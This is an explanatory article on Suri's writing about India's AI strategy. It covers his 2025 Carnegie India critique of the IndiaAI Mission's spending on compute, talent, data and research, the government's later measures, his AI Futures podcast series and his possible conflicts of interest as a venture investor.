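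That article, *A Comprehensive Framework for India's Climate Finance Strategy* (2023), argued that India's strategy should have four pillars: private money, international institutions and partnerships, a mix of financial instruments, and finance for innovation. On the podcast he and Varad Pande, a partner at the consulting firm BCG, discussed which climate technologies India should prioritise. His later work on AI addresses similar questions about who should pay for a new technology and what India should specialise in.

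The Hindustan Times published his first known article on India's AI strategy, *Winning the AI race with research talent*, on 3 November 2024. The date comes from the reading list for *India's AI Moment* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview with him. In February 2025 he argued in a cover story for Open magazine that India's states and private companies should do more to make the country tech-savvy.

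In early March, Suri published a second Hindustan Times article, *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had surprised the industry in January with a strong model that anyone could download and adapt. Suri wanted India to back this kind of open-source AI. He thought it would help Indian startups compete, while closed models would deepen India's dependence on foreign systems, a worry he also raised in his book. Open models remove only part of that dependence. An Indian company can keep using a Chinese model it has downloaded, but it still needs the Chinese developer, or another one, to publish the next version.

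### The 2025 paper

Carnegie India published Suri's fullest statement on AI, *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, on 24 February 2025. It is a critique of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 103.72 billion (about $1.3 billion). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission, which covers seven layers of what Suri calls the AI stack: computing, data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications.

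Suri accepted this list but said that in practice the government had only bought computing power and, to some extent, supported models for Indian languages. He said it had neglected talent, data and research, and he thought India would fall short of its ambition to lead in AI unless it filled those gaps.

Suri did not think it was a mistake to start with computing. Developers train AI models on specialised chips called GPUs. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the risk of a Chinese invasion made it urgent to secure a supply. MeitY had arranged for 10,000 GPUs, and in February 2025 the minister said the total would rise above 18,000. Suri complained that the focus on computing had hurt the other layers. But he also listed poor computing infrastructure among the reasons Indian research lags, and expected India's researchers to remain far behind American and Chinese ones even with the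 new chips. His plan therefore needs more money overall, since he is unlikely to want the mission to spend less on computing.

### Talent

India has the second-largest number of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Suri cited a forecast that they would outnumber Americans there by 2028. But most of the country's AI workers apply existing tools, and few do original research. People capable of such research often earn a first degree in India, go to the United States or Europe for graduate study, and stay there. The government responded with more AI courses, which do not address why people leave.

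He thought India could keep more of its top AI researchers. According to a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, nearly all of them went abroad in 2019, but by 2022 almost 20 percent were staying. This is encouraging, though most still left. The improvement came before the IndiaAI Mission existed, and the paper does not explain it, so it is hard to say which policy would continue the trend.

Suri proposed that 25 to 30 universities train top researchers, and that India invest heavily in four to six research centres with globally competitive salaries. These centres would also try to bring back Indians working abroad. He also wanted India to offer a visa to scientists from Asia, Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

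For the wider workforce, he wanted 25 to 30 technology companies to follow Microsoft, which had promised to train 10 million people in AI skills. He presumably had smaller programmes in mind, since if each company matched Microsoft's number, they would train 250 to 300 million people, about a fifth of India's population.

### Data

Indians produce enormous amounts of data, but Suri pointed out that most of it sits on platforms owned by foreign companies. Even Sarvam, a well-funded Indian AI startup, had to train its models partly on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Government departments hold useful records on ports, toll booths, farming and health, but they keep them in separate systems and often in poor condition.

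The mission's solution was a single government platform for datasets. Suri expected such a platform to be incomplete and badly labelled, and preferred several data marketplaces, some private. He also wanted a national chief data officer, who would find useful data across government and improve its quality. For Indian languages, he suggested digitising and transcribing old newspapers and broadcasts, which he thought would scale better than asking volunteers to contribute speech and text.

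His most ambitious proposal was to open up data held by Indian companies, including the telecoms company Jio, the online retailer Flipkart and the payments company PhonePe. He said this would require the right regulation and "market-based approaches", but did not say what would persuade a company to share data that gives it an advantage over competitors.

Marketplaces also have a drawback he did not discuss. He wanted Indian data to give Indian developers an edge over Google and OpenAI, but those companies could buy the data too, and they can pay more. To prevent this, India would have to restrict who could buy, which would make the market smaller and less attractive to sellers.

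### Research and the budget

India spends about 0.6 percent of its GDP on research and development, against 3 to 4 percent in countries known for innovation. Industry funds about 36 percent of this, compared with roughly 70 percent in the United States. Suri argued that the quality of India's AI research was also a problem. India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications in 2010–2019, but eighth for AI patents in 2002–2019 and fifteenth for citations over an unspecified period. In 2010–2019, 16 percent of its AI papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten countries that published most.

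The citation rank is better evidence of low quality than the patent figures. The patent figures start eight years earlier than the publication figures, so they give more weight to a time when India did little AI research. Patents also depend on fees, courts and legal protection, as Suri acknowledged. All the dated rankings stop in 2019, and Suri described the growth in Indian AI papers since then as exceptionally impressive.

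His budget figures are more direct evidence of the government's priorities. He said about 4,500 crore (43 percent) of the mission's Rs 10,372 crore went to infrastructure, 2,000 crore (19 percent) to financing startups and 990 crore (10 percent) to research centres. The 990 crore was to support three centres for five years, or 66 crore (roughly $7 million) per centre per year. Suri thought this was too little to attract the best researchers and pay for their computing and data. The three items add up to 72 percent of the budget, so some of the rest may also have been for talent and data.

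He wanted the government and businesses, especially India's large IT services companies, which have healthy balance sheets, to spend more on AI research. He also proposed 15 to 20 partnerships between companies and research institutions, more freedom for university research parks, and rules that let academics start companies based on their work. Since money was short, he advised India to concentrate on fields where it had an advantage or a particular need, such as drug design, cancer screening and crop management.

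He made the same argument in a podcast with Carnegie India's Shatakratu Sahu on 13 March 2025 and in a short Carnegie video that June.

### What India has done since

By late 2026 the government had made progress on all three fronts, but the clearest results were still in computing and models, the areas Suri said it already favoured. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the mission had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers build applications on. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that two came out in early November, and its *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the Chariot-1 models followed on 26 November.

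The mission had also approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised GPU time for 237 projects. That is enough to run about 1,060 GPUs continuously for a year, a small fraction of the 18,000 the minister had announced. The 9.3 million hours may not include the computing used for the foundation models.

Some funding has gone to talent. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported that 686 student fellowships had been awarded by July, and Business Today's *IndiaAI Fellowship Programme opens for AY 2026 27* (2026) reported another round in October. Fellowships may keep some students in research, but they don't provide the high salaries Suri wanted for established scientists.

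India still has a severe shortage of top AI researchers, by one investor's count. Rajan Anandan, who advised Suri's fund when it launched, told the government's AI summit in February 2026 that India had barely 200, compared with about 3,000 in the United States, according to Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race*.

The government has approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the country, while Suri wanted to invest deeply in four to six. He had complained that three centres were short of money, and 58 would need a far larger budget to avoid the same problem. The mission's total budget was still Rs 10,372 crore in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *India advances to Global AI power status with innovative governance model*, so extra research money would have to come from elsewhere in the mission or from other budgets.

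The 543 data and AI labs approved for smaller cities are mainly for training people. They do not open up the government and company records that Suri wanted startups to have.

One recent programme does match his list of research priorities. In December 2026 the mission and the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer centres, invited proposals for AI in cancer care, with pilot grants of up to Rs 5 million per team, according to Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). At the exchange rate in Suri's paper, each grant is worth less than $60,000, which is enough to test a product but not to run a serious research programme. There is no evidence that his paper led to this or any of the other measures. He had drawn on the ministry's 2023 expert report, so some overlap was likely anyway.

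### What he says about risk

Suri's paper is mostly about competitiveness, with only a few short passages on the risks of AI. Jobs come last among his eight recommendations on talent. He warned that AI could cause structural unemployment, or lasting job losses because the economy no longer needs certain kinds of work. Western countries are short of workers, but India has the opposite problem, so he wanted it to use AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them. He also wanted more retraining. He doesn't explain in the paper how the government could get companies to use AI this way when the same software can often do either.

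Sharing as much data as he wants raises privacy concerns. He said shared data should not identify individuals, and that data exchanges should follow the principle of consent built into India's public digital systems. He praised the country's 2023 data protection law as a step forward. These safeguards would be hard to apply to some of the data he wants to release. Payment and medical records can identify someone even without a name, and removing more detail makes them less useful for training models.

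He discussed the unethical use of AI and international guardrails in one sentence, saying India should work on both with friendly countries and promote open-source development. He also wanted India to take a bigger part in setting technical standards. Openness and guardrails can conflict, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the paper does not address this.

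It also does not discuss loss of control, the risk that people will be unable to correct or stop advanced AI systems. He may have discussed this in his many hours of podcasts, but there is no known statement of his view. He mentions military applications and the AI "arms race" only as background to US-China competition.

### AI Futures and Grand Tamasha

In 2026 Suri's work on AI was mainly broadcasting. He hosted *AI Futures*, an interview series produced with MeitY as an "intellectual prelude" to the India AI Impact Summit, which the government held in New Delhi on 16–20 February. The series continued after the summit, with eight episodes between 19 March and 5 May.

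In several of these episodes, he returned to the subject of his paper. He asked Mausam, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi, whether Indian universities could produce cutting-edge AI research. He and V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, discussed whether India could become technologically independent by 2047. In the May episode, Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay talked about what India could learn from DeepSeek. Ramakrishnan leads BharatGen, a government-backed project to build AI models for Indian languages.

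The series covered risk at greater length than the paper had. Suri and Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who led negotiations on the first binding international treaty on AI, discussed whether a global treaty was possible, who should be liable when AI causes harm, and how many office jobs it might displace. Suri talked with Raul John Aju, a 16-year-old founder, about children's data and loneliness. The series is only weak evidence that Suri's own views had changed, since an interviewer can find a topic worth discussing without revealing what he believes about it.

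An interview with Suri on Grand Tamasha, the Carnegie Endowment's podcast on India, came out on 11 March. He and the host, Milan Vaishnav, discussed the summit, India's own language models, its hopes for a "DeepSeek moment", and how AI might affect the services industry that drives much of the country's growth. The setting was friendly, as Suri had thanked Vaishnav in his paper a year earlier. Suri's latest known work on AI is the *AI Futures* episode of 5 May 2026.

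### Overlapping interests

As with his book, some of Suri's recommendations on AI could help companies like those he invests in. He wants to open up payment and shopping records, which would be very valuable to companies that work with personal data, including several in his fund's portfolio. He also recommends encouraging academics to start companies, which would give venture investors more to invest in.

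He also wanted the mission to correct a budget that gave startup finance twice as much as research centres. This advice is hard to explain as simple self-interest, because a seed investor looking for government money would more naturally have favoured startup finance. Basic research takes years to pay off, and any one fund would get little of the benefit.

He is generally open about holding both jobs. Carnegie India's staff page mentions the fund, as do his biographies in Open magazine and India's World and the descriptions of *AI Futures* episodes. The paper's author note, however, gives only his Carnegie post, although the acknowledgments list venture capital firms among those thanked for their input. Mentioning the fund in the paper would have helped readers judge the recommendations on data.

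About a year after criticising MeitY's programme, he was making a podcast with the ministry. The partnership gave him access to prominent guests and the ministry a host who had publicly pointed out gaps in its strategy. He kept asking about research and talent, but a series made to promote a government summit is unlikely to include hard questions about the government's spending. The terms, including whether the ministry paid him, are not public, and no source reports a conflict of interest.
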